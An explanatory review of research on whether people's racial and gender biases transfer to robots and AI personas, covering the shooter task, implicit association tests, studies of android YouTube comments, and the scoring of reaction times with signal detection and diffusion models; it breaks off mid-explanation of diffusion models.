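# Measuring bias toward robots and AI personas with the shooter task and the implicit association test

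## What it means to transfer a bias onto a machine

Since the 1990s social psychologists have studied prejudice with timed computer tasks that measure small differences in how quickly people respond to different groups. Robotics researchers later borrowed these tasks to find out whether people treat a machine that looks Black, White, male or female as they treat people of that group. *Robots Can Be More Than Black And White* (Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2019) describes an online experiment in which a player sees one or more empty background scenes and then a scene containing Nao, a humanoid robot the size of a large toy. The researchers had recoloured its shell brown, using the skin tone of an Indian woman in a photograph. The robot holds a gun or something harmless, such as a soda can. The picture stays up for 850 milliseconds, and the player must press one key to shoot or another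 to hold fire.

The game is a version of the shooter task, which psychologists designed with pictures of Black and White men. Suppose the player takes longer to decide not to shoot an unarmed dark robot than an unarmed pale one. The robot has no ancestry and belongs to no community, so the hesitation cannot come from anything the player knows about it as an individual. One explanation is that the robot's colour triggers the player's associations with dark-skinned people. According to the bias-transfer claim, a bias that people hold about a human group also shapes their responses to an artificial agent that resembles the group. "Artificial agent" here means anything artificial that people can interact with as if it were someone, including robots, avatars, voice assistants, chatbots and AI personas. An AI persona may resemble the group only in its name, voice or manner.

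Let H be the difference in a person's responses to two human groups, for instance the extra time needed to spare an unarmed Black man compared with an unarmed White one. Let R be the matching difference between two robots that differ only in colour. In the weak sense, bias transfer means that H and R are in the same direction. *Robots and racism* (Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues, 2018) provides this kind of evidence, reporting a shooter bias toward both Black people and robots coloured to look Black. The word "transfer" suggests something stronger, that H causes R. If so, people with a large H should tend to have a large R, and people whose H is zero should have an R of zero. Group averages cannot test this, because the players who hesitate over Black men may not be the ones who hesitate over dark robots.

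The philosopher Robert Sparrow, a co-author of the 2018 experiment, sets out when a robot would have a race in *Do robots have race?* (2019). He starts from the view, common in anthropology and social theory, that race is a social relation, and that people have a race because others recognise them as members of a racialised group, whatever their genes or ancestry. He argues that a robot has a race if people identify it as White, Black or Asian and this identification shapes their behaviour in ways "relevantly analogous" to the ways race shapes dealings between humans. If people call a robot Black on a questionnaire but treat it exactly like any other robot, the robot meets only the first condition.

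### Disliking robots, and disliking what a robot resembles

Many people respond less warmly to robots than to humans, whatever the robot's colour. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled 146 studies in which people dealt either with a human or with an artificial partner that performed equally well. People liked the artificial partners less, by about a third of a standard deviation, and behaved less generously toward them, by about two thirds. Because this is a response to machines as a category, it shifts a person's responses to the pale robot and the dark robot equally and, in the notation above, leaves R at zero.

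People can also stereotype a robot as a robot, whatever race or gender its appearance suggests. According to Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?*, Jaime Banks and Kevin Koban found in 2022 that a humanoid's light or dark skin tone and its stereotypically male or female traits had "scant influence" on how people stereotyped it. Their participants seemed to stereotype the robot as a "nonhuman agent" instead. An experiment on bias transfer therefore has to compare robots with one another. Comparing robots with people also picks up a general coolness toward robots, so a researcher can't learn anything about race from finding that players shoot robots faster than humans.

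Bias in an AI model's own outputs is a separate question. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, published in PNAS, by giving language models prompts modelled on a psychological test of association.

### The media equation

The usual reason to expect transfer is the media equation, the thesis of a 1996 book by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass that people respond to computers and television as they respond to real people and places. Nass and his colleagues pursued the idea under the name Computers Are Social Actors and found a small case of bias transfer. People treated computers with female voices differently from computers with male voices, according to a summary by the book's publisher, CSLI Publications. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), an account of how people respond to chatbots, reports that such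 effects appeared even in users who denied that computers warranted social treatment.

Reeves and Nass gave an evolutionary explanation. For almost all of human history only living creatures behaved socially, so people developed fast, automatic responses to social cues and no separate ones for machines. If this is right, the effect should hold for everyone, regardless of experience. Sparrow finds the idea especially persuasive for machines with bodies, since people already see happiness in a robot's smile and look where its arm points.

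The best-known experiment behind the thesis has not replicated on desktop computers, where it was first run. In 1994 Nass and his colleagues had students take a lesson from a computer that praised its own teaching. Some students then rated the lesson on the same computer and others on an identical one in the next room. Those who used the tutoring computer gave higher ratings, 5.6 against 4.5 on a ten-point index, as though they were being polite to it. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, followed the original scripts with 132 participants and found 5.7 in both conditions. She concludes that people respond socially to technology only while it is new, and she expects social responses to chatbots and robots to fade too. But the original difference may also have been chance, since it came from about 20 people and samples that small often produce large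 differences that later vanish. Heyselaar also allows that her participants may have been polite on both computers because people now assume all computers are connected.

Zhou and colleagues' pooled results are mixed. People's willingness to rely on a partner under uncertainty and their tendency to fall into step with one were nearly identical for humans and artificial agents, with differences of 0.02 standard deviations or less. But people were clearly less generous toward the agents and attributed less responsibility to them. Zhou and colleagues also discuss an older theory, the Threshold Model of Social Influence, which holds that automatic reactions are the same toward humans and machines, while deliberate ones depend on believing that the other party is human. If that is right, bias should transfer most easily in a game with an 850-millisecond limit and least in a considered decision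 about a robot.

The media equation and bias transfer are only loosely linked. Someone could treat a robot as a social partner without seeing race in it, or regard it as an object and still hesitate because its dark surface brings to mind dark-skinned people and, through them, danger. Evidence about whether people are still polite to computers therefore bears only indirectly on transfer.

### Asking people, and timing them

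An explicit measure is a questionnaire, a rating or a stated choice. An implicit measure is a task in which researchers infer an attitude from people's speed or errors. The main implicit measures in this field are the shooter task and the implicit association test (IAT). The IAT is a sorting task that compares how fast people respond when each of two categories shares a key with one attribute (Black with bad and White with good, for example) and when the pairings are reversed.

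Psychologists turned to reaction times because people may hide their attitudes or may not know them. Both concerns also apply to robots. Scientific American describes a 2026 study in which Jiangen He, Wanqi Zhang and Jessica Barfield asked more than 1,000 Americans to pick robot colours for different jobs. When participants chose skin-toned robots, their choices followed ethnic stereotypes about work, but they gave practical reasons, saying that white looks clean in a hospital and dark colours hide the dirt on a building site. Researchers can't tell from the answers alone whether those reasons were sincere, polite, or mistaken about what drove the choice. Roughly half the choices went to silver or teal robots, and Jiangen He's impression is that people avoid racially sensitive choices as the robot gets more humanlike. A timed task gives people less room to avoid such choices.

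A timed answer is not necessarily truer than a self-report. *Self-report measures outperform implicit tools in assessing thoughts and feelings* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes an article in which the psychologists Olivier Corneille and Bertram Gawronski argue that self-reports are better for measuring most of what psychologists want to know. How to interpret a slow key press also depends on what "implicit" means, which is still disputed.

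Many people take "implicit" to mean unconscious. Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji, who introduced the idea of implicit attitudes in 1995, defined them as traces of past experience that a person cannot identify, or cannot identify accurately, by introspection. But *Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures* (Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick, 2022) points out that most people who take an IAT quickly notice that they slow down and make more mistakes in one of the two pairings, even though many are surprised by the feedback they get afterwards. The paper proposes keeping "implicit bias" for cases where social cues affect a person's behaviour without the person being aware of the effect, and no longer treating a score on an implicit measure as an instance of it.

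Others take "implicit" to mean automatic. Jan De Houwer and colleagues proposed this in 2009 and warned that automaticity covers several independent features: whether people are aware of the response, intend it, need mental effort to produce it and can control it. Gawronski and colleagues agree that responses on these tasks are presumably unintended and hard to control, but add that the same is true of many tasks nobody calls implicit, and that a person can be fully aware of an unintended response.

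On the most modest reading, "implicit" means only "indirectly measured". Greenwald and Banaji adopted this position in 2017, stating that indirect does not mean unconscious. In *Implicit?*, Corneille and Hütter (2020) argue that this reading is hard to apply consistently. Their example is a review by Greenwald and Calvin Lai that opens with attitudes "of which the actor may lack awareness" and ends with a warning against reading "implicit" as "unconscious". Corneille and Hütter advise attitude researchers to drop the word. So do Corneille and Bena (2022) in *The "Implicit Bias" Wording Is a Relic*, who prefer "unconscious social categorization effect" where that is what researchers mean.

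In the robot experiments, the procedure guarantees only the indirect sense. A player who is slow to spare the dark Nao may be unaware of the delay, or may notice it and be unable to stop it. Reaction times alone do not distinguish these cases.

### What a score has to live up to

Psychologists judge these scores, like those of any test, by their reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same person the same score, either on repetition or across its halves. If players' scores change erratically from one day to the next, the game is unreliable. Construct validity is whether a score reflects what researchers say it measures. A game in which a dark gun is hard to see against a dark hand may be testing eyesight. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts some other behaviour, such as whether the players who hesitated most over the dark robot also keep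 farther away from one in a corridor.

Priming, in which an earlier question or picture makes an idea more available and so affects later responses, can interfere with measurements of this transfer. A survey about Black and White Americans just before the game may make a player think of race when a dark robot appears. Critics raised this objection to the 2018 experiment, whose participants had filled in such a survey first.

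### From a coloured shell to a design decision

People who cite these experiments often want to draw conclusions about how to build robots. Drawing such a conclusion from the results with the brown Nao takes six steps.

1. *Appearance to perceived group.* The player has to see the colour as a sign of a human group, and of the group the researchers had in mind. Addison and colleagues' participants spread the brown Nao over several ethnic labels, Latino most often. Some people may see only a brown toy.
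2. *Perceived group to response.* Seeing the group has to change how fast or how accurately the player answers. Someone who would call the robot Black if asked may give it no thought during the game. A delay can also arise with no group involved, as with the gun that is hard to see.
3. *Responses to score.* Researchers boil dozens of key presses down to one number. Addison and colleagues threw out players with less than 80 per cent correct answers and averaged the logarithms of the reaction times on correct trials, while the usual IAT score, the D score, divides a difference in mean times by the person's own variability. Other rules applied to the same key presses can give another result.
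4. *Score to trait or situation.* The number may reflect something lasting in the player, or the set of pictures and the mood of that afternoon. Addison and colleagues found a difference between black and white robots in a game with those two colours, and did not find it again with other players in a game that included brown robots. A group average can also recur from study to study while the individuals behind it change places. Such an average describes how people respond in a setting, and it gives no licence to call one particular player biased.
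5. *Score to behaviour.* Nobody shoots at care robots. The score has to forecast something people do with real machines, such as following a robot's advice or refusing its help.
6. *Behaviour to design.* A good forecast still leaves a decision about values. Sparrow expects that a White medical robot might fare differently from a Black one in a practice with mostly African-American patients, which looks like a reason to match robots to their users. He also warns that a new class of machines that people understand as Black or Brown servants would reinforce old prejudices.

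Each link can fail while the others hold. A shooter-task difference could appear in every laboratory without predicting how people treat a hospital robot. Conversely, people might avoid a dark robot in a corridor for reasons that a timed game doesn't detect. Some arguments about design also need only part of the chain. Sparrow, for example, objects that nearly all humanoid robots have white surfaces. If people see those robots as White, he argues, the lack of variety does harm in the same way as a lack of variety on television, regardless of anyone's reaction times.

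## How people come to see race or gender in a machine

The brown Nao's only cue to race is the colour of its shell. Most machines that people place in a human group have several cues. *Gender and Age Stereotypes in Robotics for Eldercare* lists body shape, face, hair length and voice among the cues that make people see a robot as male or female. For race, Sparrow adds accent, name, the robot's job and the setting in which people meet it.

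A cue can also be something people are told about a robot, with no change in its appearance. In *National Stereotypes and Robots' Perception*, Spatola, Anier and colleagues (2019) told different people that the same robot came from different countries. *Bots against Bias* (Seaborn, 2024), a review of bias in robotics research, reports that participants' ratings of the robot's warmth and competence followed stereotypes about the stated country.

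### Race as recognition

People sort one another into races by accent, status and profession as well as by skin, hair and facial features, and the rules differ between places and periods. Sparrow calls race a social relation in this sense, which is why he thinks a robot could have a race without genes or parents.

In the account of human race that Sparrow starts from, others must recognise people as members of a group, and people must also recognise themselves as members. He drops the second condition for robots, though he remarks that machines which learn from how people treat them may one day recognise a racial identity of their own. A robot's race in his sense therefore requires less than a person's. This matters little for research on bias transfer, which concerns only what people do.

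Sparrow also bases his argument on robots that represent particular people or nations. Martine Rothblatt commissioned Bina48, a talking robot head, as a likeness of her African-American partner, Bina. A team in the United Arab Emirates named a robot Ibn Sina after the medieval philosopher and gave it a turban, olive skin and a long grey beard. Sparrow says neither robot could represent its subject unless people recognised its race. But a painted portrait can also depend on viewers recognising its subject's race, and nobody thinks the canvas has a race. These robots show that a machine can depict a member of a group, but not that people treat the machine as they treat the group.

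Sparrow's historical example is "Rastus the mechanical man", which the Westinghouse Corporation toured around the United States in the 1930s. Rastus had black rubber skin, caricatured African features and a sharecropper's cotton overalls. In its act, someone shot an apple off its head. Sparrow reasons that if a black surface could make Rastus Black, white surfaces may make Nao and similar robots White, though he grants that this is not proof. The inference is weak, because Rastus's face, costume and name also marked it as Black, while Nao has only its colour.

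### White bodies in servants' jobs

Sparrow used the ABOT database, which contains photographs of robots scored for how human they look, to count how many robots are white. He kept the 125 robots with a score of 25 or more, which left out only the most obviously non-humanoid. Of these, 61 were white all over, apart from grey or black moving parts, and another 29 were mostly white with some other colour. The rest were silver (16), a bright colour such as blue or red (14), grey (2), or black or brown (3). So 72 per cent were wholly or mostly white and about 2 per cent were black or brown.

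Several companies told Ackerman (2018, *Humans Show Racial Bias Towards Robots of Different Colors*) that they make robots white because the color suits the decor of people's homes. Sparrow suspects that engineers copy the white machines of classic science fiction, which imagined a White future.

We cannot tell from a count of surface colours how many of these robots people see as White. Sparrow suggests that even silver and gold robots may count as White, because in Europe and North America White people are treated as the norm and only others stand out by their colour. This may be right, but it is hard to test. If people see white, silver and gold robots all as White, a researcher needs to know what a humanoid robot without a race would look like, and Sparrow leaves open whether anyone can build one.

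A robot's job may also affect the race people see in it. The word "robot" comes from a Czech word for forced labour, and Sparrow reads the robot uprisings of science fiction as stories about slave revolt. He writes that modern robots have "White bodies but servile (read 'Black') souls". He leaves it to experiments to find out whether the white body or the servile role has more influence on how people see a given robot.

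Work on human faces suggests that a robot's role could matter a good deal. People are more likely to categorise the same face as Black when it appears with low-status clothes and as White with high-status clothes, and the effect grows as the face becomes more ambiguous. Most robots are far more ambiguous than any face. He, Zhang and Barfield (2025) report in *From Human Bias to Robot Choice* that occupation also changes which robot colours people choose, though choosing a colour for a job is not the same as seeing a race in a robot whose colour is already set.

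Even specialists disagree about what race, if any, a particular machine suggests. Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus is mostly white with a black head. According to Scientific American, the digital ethics expert Davi Ottenheimer thought Tesla's 2021 presentation of it evoked blackface and the fantasy of a controllable Black servant. Sparrow is inclined to read the design as White. The anthropologist Lionel Obadia suspects that scholars who concentrate on race end up seeing it in every colour scheme.

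### What people wrote about three androids

Androids are robots built to look almost exactly like people, so they carry many cues to race and gender. Strait, Sánchez Ramos and colleagues (2018), in *Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities*, used YouTube comments to compare three female-looking androids: Bina48, which was the only Black-looking android that they knew of, Nadine, which looks White, and Yangyang, which looks East Asian. They chose one video of each robot and matched the videos as closely as they could on content, age and number of views. For comparison, they added videos of the singer Beyoncé Knowles, the actor Cameron Diaz and the model Liu Wen.

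On 1 September 2017 the researchers downloaded all 1,209 comments, 535 of them about the robots. They dropped duplicates and comments that were unintelligible, off topic or not in English, and merged consecutive comments by the same person, which left 677. Six research assistants who did not know the hypotheses coded each comment as positive, neutral or negative, and as dehumanising or not. A comment counted as dehumanising if it objectified its subject (by sexualising her, for instance), drew on racial stereotypes, contained verbal hostility or described violence. The coders agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.83 for dehumanisation and 0.86 for tone, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

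| Subject of the video | Comments coded | Dehumanising |
|---|---|---|
| Bina48 (android, looks Black) | 90 | 42% |
| Yangyang (android, looks East Asian) | 76 | 36% |
| Nadine (android, looks White) | 162 | 18% |
| Beyoncé Knowles | 181 | 11% |
| Liu Wen | 46 | 17% |
| Cameron Diaz | 122 | 13% |

Comments on Bina48 were more than twice as likely to be dehumanising as comments on Nadine, and those on Yangyang about twice as likely. Comments on Bina48 were also the most negative in tone, averaging −0.66 on a scale where −1 means entirely negative, but those on Yangyang (−0.37) were no more negative than those on Nadine (−0.38). Many dehumanising remarks were cheerful in tone.

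The rows for the three women make this result harder to interpret as bias transfer. The gap between the Black-looking and the White-looking robot (R) is 24 percentage points, while the gap between the Black and the White woman (H) is minus 2. These commenters showed no bias against the Black woman that could have carried over to the robot. Strait and colleagues point out that the women's fame may have drawn admirers and softened the comments, and they call for a repeat with women who are not celebrities, which would supply the missing human comparison.

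The robot half also has a weakness. It has only one robot per group, so nobody can separate the effect of a robot's apparent race from that of its other features. Bina48, for example, is a head without a body, which viewers might find unpleasant whatever its colour. YouTube commenters also read one another's comments, and one racist joke can prompt several more, so 90 comments represent fewer than 90 independent judgements.

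The comments are especially useful as evidence that people see race in a machine because nobody had asked the commenters about race. When someone applies a racial stereotype to Bina48 unprompted, they have seen a race in it. But the reported rates combine racial, sexual and hostile remarks, so we can't tell how often this happened. Gender alone draws a lot of abuse. In an earlier study of 2,000 comments on 24 robots, members of the same team classed more than 40 per cent of the comments on female-looking androids as abusive.

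### When "robot" is the category that counts

Banks and Koban (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *A Kind Apart*. In their experiment, a humanoid's skin tone and sex cues had "scant influence" because participants seemed to stereotype it as a robot. This makes sense if people stereotype by whichever category tells them most. Someone who already expects robots to be tireless and unfeeling would infer little more from a robot's skin tone.

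The two results can both be right, and the most obvious reason is that the robots differed in how human they looked. Strait and colleagues note that androids often pass for human at first glance, and a viewer who partly mistakes a machine for a woman will easily see her as Black or White. Viewers see a plainly mechanical robot as a robot first. Human-likeness can't be the whole explanation, though, because Bartneck and colleagues found their shooter bias with robots that nobody would mistake for people.

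Androids also give stronger cues than standard humanoids with an altered skin tone. An android copies a real person, so its face, hair and skin all suggest the same group. Changing a standard humanoid's skin tone alters only one cue and leaves the others neutral or contradictory, and viewers may take the new colour for paint.

YouTube commenters are strangers with little to lose, unlike participants in an experiment, who know that a researcher will read what they say. They also select themselves. Suppose 1,000 people watch a video and 50 of them are hostile to the robot because of its apparent race. If one in ten of the hostile viewers comments, and one in a hundred of the others, the video gets about 5 hostile comments and 9 or 10 others. The hostile 5% of viewers would then have written about a third of the comments. If all 1,000 had rated the robot on a questionnaire, those 50 would hardly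 have changed the average.

To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to put the same racial cues on an android and on an obvious machine, and collect both ratings and free comments on each. Nobody in this literature has done so. The closest evidence is a set of null results that are hard to interpret. In *Does Removing Stereotype Priming Remove Bias?*, Ogunyale, Bryant and Howard (2018) showed 198 people videos of a small humanoid robot, either black or white, making emotional gestures. The robot's colour made no significant difference to which emotions people saw or how intense they thought them. The researchers attribute this to the fact that viewers were not primed with human stereotypes. But as Seaborn notes, they did not check whether viewers saw the robot as having a race. If viewers did not, the experiment could not have detected bias, with or without priming.

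Obadia has watched people interact with robots in Europe and Asia, and told Scientific American that race had not emerged as a significant factor. He mainly objects that researchers are generalising from American participants and racial categories. Sparrow would partly agree, since he expects the same robot to have different races in different places. Field observation can miss small differences in behaviour, but Obadia's findings are evidence against the idea that race is the main thing people notice in a robot.

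### Hair, pitch and avatar faces

Researchers have studied gender cues more than racial ones, and a small change in a robot's appearance can alter how people judge it. In 2012 Friederike Eyssel, later a co-author of Bartneck's shooter experiment, and Frank Hegel compared a robot with short hair to one with long hair. According to *How Can I Help You?*, a study of the gender people expect conversational agents to have, people saw the short-haired robot as more agentic (assertive and capable) and the long-haired one as more communal (warm and caring). They also thought the short-haired "male" robot was better suited to repairing technical equipment and the long-haired "female" one to looking after a household.

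Voice is the main cue for agents without bodies. Nass and his colleagues showed in the 1990s that people link a high-pitched synthetic voice to a female computer and a low-pitched one to a male computer. Designers have since tried to make voices that sound neither male nor female. *The design of neutrality* (Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli, 2026) describes Project Q, a voice pitched where the usual male range (85 to 180 hertz) overlaps with the usual female one (140 to 255 hertz). About half of the 4,600 non-binary people who evaluated it could not tell its gender, and the rest heard a man or a woman.

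A gendered voice may have less effect when the robot's body is plainly mechanical. Reina and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which the robot Nao told stories in a male, female or neutral voice. The voice did not significantly affect listeners' attitudes or how absorbed they were, and the experimenters suspected that Nao does not look human enough for people to form gendered expectations of it. This fits the human-likeness explanation for the conflicting findings on race.

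Reina and colleagues' own experiment tested faces for a virtual assistant on 120 men, 119 women and 120 non-binary people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland, who were told they were giving feedback on a prototype. Each person rated nine computer-generated faces, three masculine, three feminine and three neutral, on seven-point scales for agency and communion, and also on how likeable and attractive they were and how willing the person would be to interact with them. The gender of the face made no significant difference to ratings of agency or communion. If Eyssel and Hegel's result had carried over, the masculine faces would have scored higher on agency and the feminine ones higher on communion.

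This null result is more informative than most because the sample was large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting even a small interaction between the avatar's gender and the participant's. The faces also came from an earlier study in which people rated them as clearly different in masculinity and femininity. Participants could evidently see the gender of the faces, and on average it didn't change their opinion of them. Reina and colleagues conclude that subtle facial cues are too weak to set off gender stereotypes. But each participant saw all nine faces, and after a few, many must have realised that the study was about gender and evened out their answers.

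The averages also hid differences between individuals. Participants' scores on a questionnaire about hostile sexism (antagonism toward women) were linked to their judgements of agency and communion, and the link varied with the avatar's gender and their own. Bias transfer in the strong sense requires a link of this kind, but both measures were questionnaires, so people who like to be consistent can produce the link deliberately.

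### Asking without suggesting the answer

Most researchers check whether people see race or gender in an agent by asking participants which group it belongs to. But a question such as "What race is this robot?" implies that the robot has one. Participants generally try to be helpful, so they pick an answer, perhaps one they had not thought of before being asked. Psychologists call this a demand effect.

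Barfield (2024), in *The Role of Name, Origin, and Voice Accent*, showed 48 Americans videos of Misty II, a small robot with a screen for a face, speaking in an American, Mexican or Chinese accent and in a male or female voice. The expected answers were unusually easy to guess. In one version, for example, the robot introduced itself as Maria and said it was built in Mexico and spoke Spanish and one other language. Participants named the intended ethnicity 99 per cent of the time for the American version, 87.5 per cent for the Chinese and 84 per cent for the Mexican. They identified the intended gender almost every time.

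Barfield concludes that a few spoken cues are enough to give a robot an ethnic identity. But somebody who has just heard that a robot comes from Mexico can answer correctly without thinking of it as Mexican in any way that would affect how they treat it. Every participant also heard all six versions, which made the contrast hard to miss. Name, origin and accent always changed together, so the results don't show the effect of accent alone.

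The easiest remedy is to let people decline to assign a race. Bartneck and colleagues included a "does not apply" option in their question about the robots' race, and Bartneck told Ackerman that only 11 per cent of participants chose it. Sparrow considers the worry about priming slightly misplaced here, because researchers also want to know people's conscious attributions. Still, a list of races with an opt-out at the end presents race as a normal thing for a robot to have.

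Asking participants the race of an object that plainly has none would help show how much the question itself shapes their answers. Sparrow asks for a control of this kind, to check whether any object in a colour that people associate with a race would change their behaviour. Bartneck remarked to Scientific American that nobody cares about the colour of a washing machine. If a sizeable share of participants assigned a race to a brown washing machine when a questionnaire asked for one, the 11 per cent would be much weaker evidence that people see race in robots.

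Sparrow also suggests hiding the question among others about the robot's traits, or leaving it out and asking people to describe the robot in their own words. *Why Robots Should Be Social*, a paper on robots that learn from people, contains an informal example of open description. At an exhibition in London's Science Museum, visitors left 114 comments on the looks and behaviour of LightHead, a robot whose designers meant it to seem childlike and gender-neutral. Visitors compared it to a baby, a doll or something similar in 23 comments, and did not call it male or female in any of the 114.

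van Rijn, Mertes and colleagues (2024), in *Giving Robots a Voice*, made open description more systematic. They showed people pictures of 175 robots and asked for words describing their impression of each. Later participants rated how well the earlier words fitted, added their own and flagged any they thought inappropriate, and a word disappeared after two flags. No researcher chose the categories beforehand, so a racial or gendered word that survived would be one that several people found apt. The flagging is a drawback for this purpose, because people may remove a racial word for being offensive even if they privately agree with it.

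Open descriptions also capture some perceptions better than others. If White is the unmarked norm, as Sparrow says, people may mention race when a robot looks Black but not when it looks White, just as they might when describing a stranger. People who don't mention a white robot's race may therefore see no race in it, or may see it as White and take that for granted. Similarly, if people think of machines as male by default, those who don't mention LightHead's gender may see none or may see it as male.

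Mouse-tracking records the path of the cursor while a participant categorizes a face. The participant moves the cursor from the bottom of the screen to one of two labels in the upper corners, and a path that bends toward the other label indicates that the person was also drawn to that answer. Freeman, Pauker and Sanchez used the method with mixed-race human faces in *A perceptual pathway to bias*. White participants who lived in areas with little contact between races tended to swing the cursor abruptly between "White" and "Black" on the way to an answer, and the more they did so, the less they trusted mixed-race people. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Where We Live Affects Our Bias Against Mixed-Race Individuals*, the method is appealing because people can consciously change a survey answer but have less control over the path of their hand.

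When participants sort robots by race, a cursor that moves directly to "Black" would suggest that the category came readily, and a wavering one would suggest that the participant was guessing. Researchers have already tracked people's cursors as they sorted pictures into robots and humans. But mouse-tracking does not remove the demand effect, because the labels are on the screen from the start. It shows how easily people can assign a race to a robot when the task requires it, but not whether they would do so unasked.

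Researchers must also decide what to do with participants who see a different race or gender from the one the robot was designed to have. In *The effect of service robot occupational gender stereotypes*, 90 people judged a hotel reception robot designed to look either female, matching the job's stereotype, or male. Four of the 44 who saw the female version took it for male, and 8 of the 46 who saw the male version took it for female. The researchers dropped these 12 and found that the rest were more willing to use the female version, which scored 5.81 on average against 5.33 for the male version.

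Dropping the 12 viewers who did not perceive the intended gender isolates the effect of a gender that people did perceive. It also makes the two groups less comparable, because the male version lost 17 per cent of its viewers and the female version 9 per cent, and those dropped may have differed from the others in their views about gender or just in how closely they were looking. The p-value was 0.031, so including the 12 could have made the result non-significant. A hotel would also have to serve people who did not perceive the intended gender, so the result for all 90 viewers is more relevant to it.

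## How the shooter task works

Robot versions of the shooter task test whether people respond differently to a machine depending on the group they see it as belonging to. The meaning of the scores depends on what psychologists had already learned from the task with human targets.

In February 1999, four plain-clothes police officers in the Bronx fired 41 shots at Amadou Diallo, an unarmed 22-year-old West African immigrant who had reached into his pocket. Nobody can say whether the officers would have given a White man more time, but psychologists can put the same choice to many people under controlled conditions. They developed the shooter task to find out whether, and why, police officers are more likely to shoot Black suspects than White ones, according to *Modeling Decision Processes in the Use of Lethal Force* (Harder, 2020). *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (Correll, Park and colleagues,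 2002) introduced the version that most later researchers have used.

### One round of the game

Each trial starts with a fixation point, followed by one to four empty scenes, such as a park, a railway station or a hotel entrance. Each scene lasts a random time between 500 and 1,000 milliseconds. Then a young man appears in the last scene, holding either a gun or a harmless object (a silver can, a silver camera, a black phone or a black wallet). The player presses "shoot" with one hand if the man has a gun and "don't shoot" with the other if he does not. Because the number and length of the scenes vary, the player never knows when or where the man will appear.

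Correll and colleagues photographed ten Black and ten White men, each twice with a gun and twice with another object. The 80 pictures form a two-by-two design, with 20 for each combination of race and object type. Half the pictures of each group show a gun, so race doesn't predict whether a target is armed, and a player could get every trial right by looking only at the men's hands.

Players earned 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one. They lost 20 for shooting an unarmed man, 40 for failing to shoot an armed one and 10 for taking longer than 850 milliseconds. The researchers meant these payoffs to weakly resemble the stakes for a police officer. The payoffs also make shooting the better guess, since a player who can't see the object loses 5 points on average by shooting and 17.5 by not shooting. A general readiness to shoot is therefore a sensible response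 to the rules, and only a difference between Black and White targets counts as shooter bias.

In the first experiment, 40 students, 39 of them White, answered correctly on about 96 per cent of trials. On average, they shot armed Black men after 544 milliseconds and armed White men after 554. They took 634 milliseconds to decide not to shoot unarmed Black men and 623 for unarmed White men. Afterwards they could not tell the faces of the Black men they had seen from new ones, although the researchers had asked them to pay attention to faces. The men's race affected the students' speed even though the students remembered almost nothing about the individual men.

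### From reaction times to one score

To calculate these averages, Correll and colleagues dropped the 7 per cent of trials with wrong or late answers. They took the logarithm of each remaining reaction time before averaging, which keeps a few very slow answers from dominating the result. They then tested for an interaction, meaning that the effect of the target's race depends on whether he is armed.

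An invented player shows how this works. Suppose her mean times, in milliseconds, are:

| | Black targets | White targets |
|---|---|---|
| Armed | 540 | 555 |
| Unarmed | 640 | 620 |

Her score is the extra time she needs to spare an unarmed Black man plus the time she saves in shooting an armed one: (640 − 620) + (555 − 540) = 35 milliseconds. On the logarithmic scale the sum is about 0.059. The score isn't affected by general slowness toward a group. If she were 20 milliseconds slower with every Black man, armed or not, the two parts would cancel and her score would be zero. The score also doesn't show where the bias lies. A player who was 35 milliseconds quicker to shoot armed Black men and showed no difference with unarmed men would also score 35, so researchers usually report the armed and unarmed comparisons as well. In the 2002 experiment the score was about 21 milliseconds, split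 almost evenly between the two comparisons.

This interaction score is the usual form of H, the difference in a person's responses to two human groups.

### Errors and the threshold for shooting

With a shorter deadline, the bias shows up in errors instead of speed. When Correll and colleagues gave players 630 milliseconds to respond in a second experiment, the differences in speed disappeared, but players failed to shoot 2.46 of every 20 armed White men, compared with 1.48 of every 20 armed Black men. They wrongly shot 3.29 of every 20 unarmed Black men, compared with 2.40 of every 20 unarmed White men.

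Signal detection theory splits errors like these into two parts. It treats every target as having some degree of apparent threat, higher on average for armed men, and assumes that the player shoots whenever the threat exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the player tells armed from unarmed men. The threshold, written c, is how much threat the player needs to see before shooting. Let h be the proportion of armed men the player shoots and f the proportion of unarmed men. Then

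d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ × [z(h) + z(f)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. When c is zero the player favours neither answer, and when it is negative the player leans toward shooting.

Suppose another invented player shoots 90 per cent of armed Black men and 20 per cent of unarmed ones, compared with 80 and 10 per cent for White men. His d′ is 2.12 for both groups, so he is equally good at telling armed men from unarmed ones. But his c is −0.22 for Black men and +0.22 for White men. Players in the second experiment showed a similar pattern, with a smaller gap in c. Their d′ was 2.48 for Black targets and 2.47 for White ones, while their c was −0.24 and 0.03.

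If a player makes no errors of one type, the z-score for that error rate is infinite, so researchers replace the zero with a small proportion, usually 1/(2n) for n trials. When the deadline is long and errors are few, a person's c can depend largely on a few key presses and this correction.

A lower threshold does not prove that a player needs less certainty before shooting. One player might shoot a Black man when 60 per cent sure that he has a gun, but a White man only when 80 per cent sure. Another might need the same certainty for both, but be more likely to see a wallet as a gun when a Black man holds it. The two players would make the same errors and have the same c. Correll and colleagues favoured the second explanation because of an experiment that Keith Payne published in 2001. His participants saw a Black or a White face and then had to say whether an object was a gun or a hand tool.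 They recognised guns faster after Black faces, even though the task involved no shooting.

### Diffusion models

A drift-diffusion model uses the speed of the answers as well as their accuracy. In this model, evidence builds up over time until it reaches one of two boundaries, "shoot" or "don't shoot", and the player then gives that answer. Written as an equation, the change in evidence x over a short time dt is

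dx = v dt + s dW

where v is the drift rate, the average speed at which evidence builds up, and s dW is random noise. Researchers estimate v for each kind of target, along with the starting point, the distance between the boundaries (a measure of caution) and the time the player needs for seeing the picture and pressing the key.

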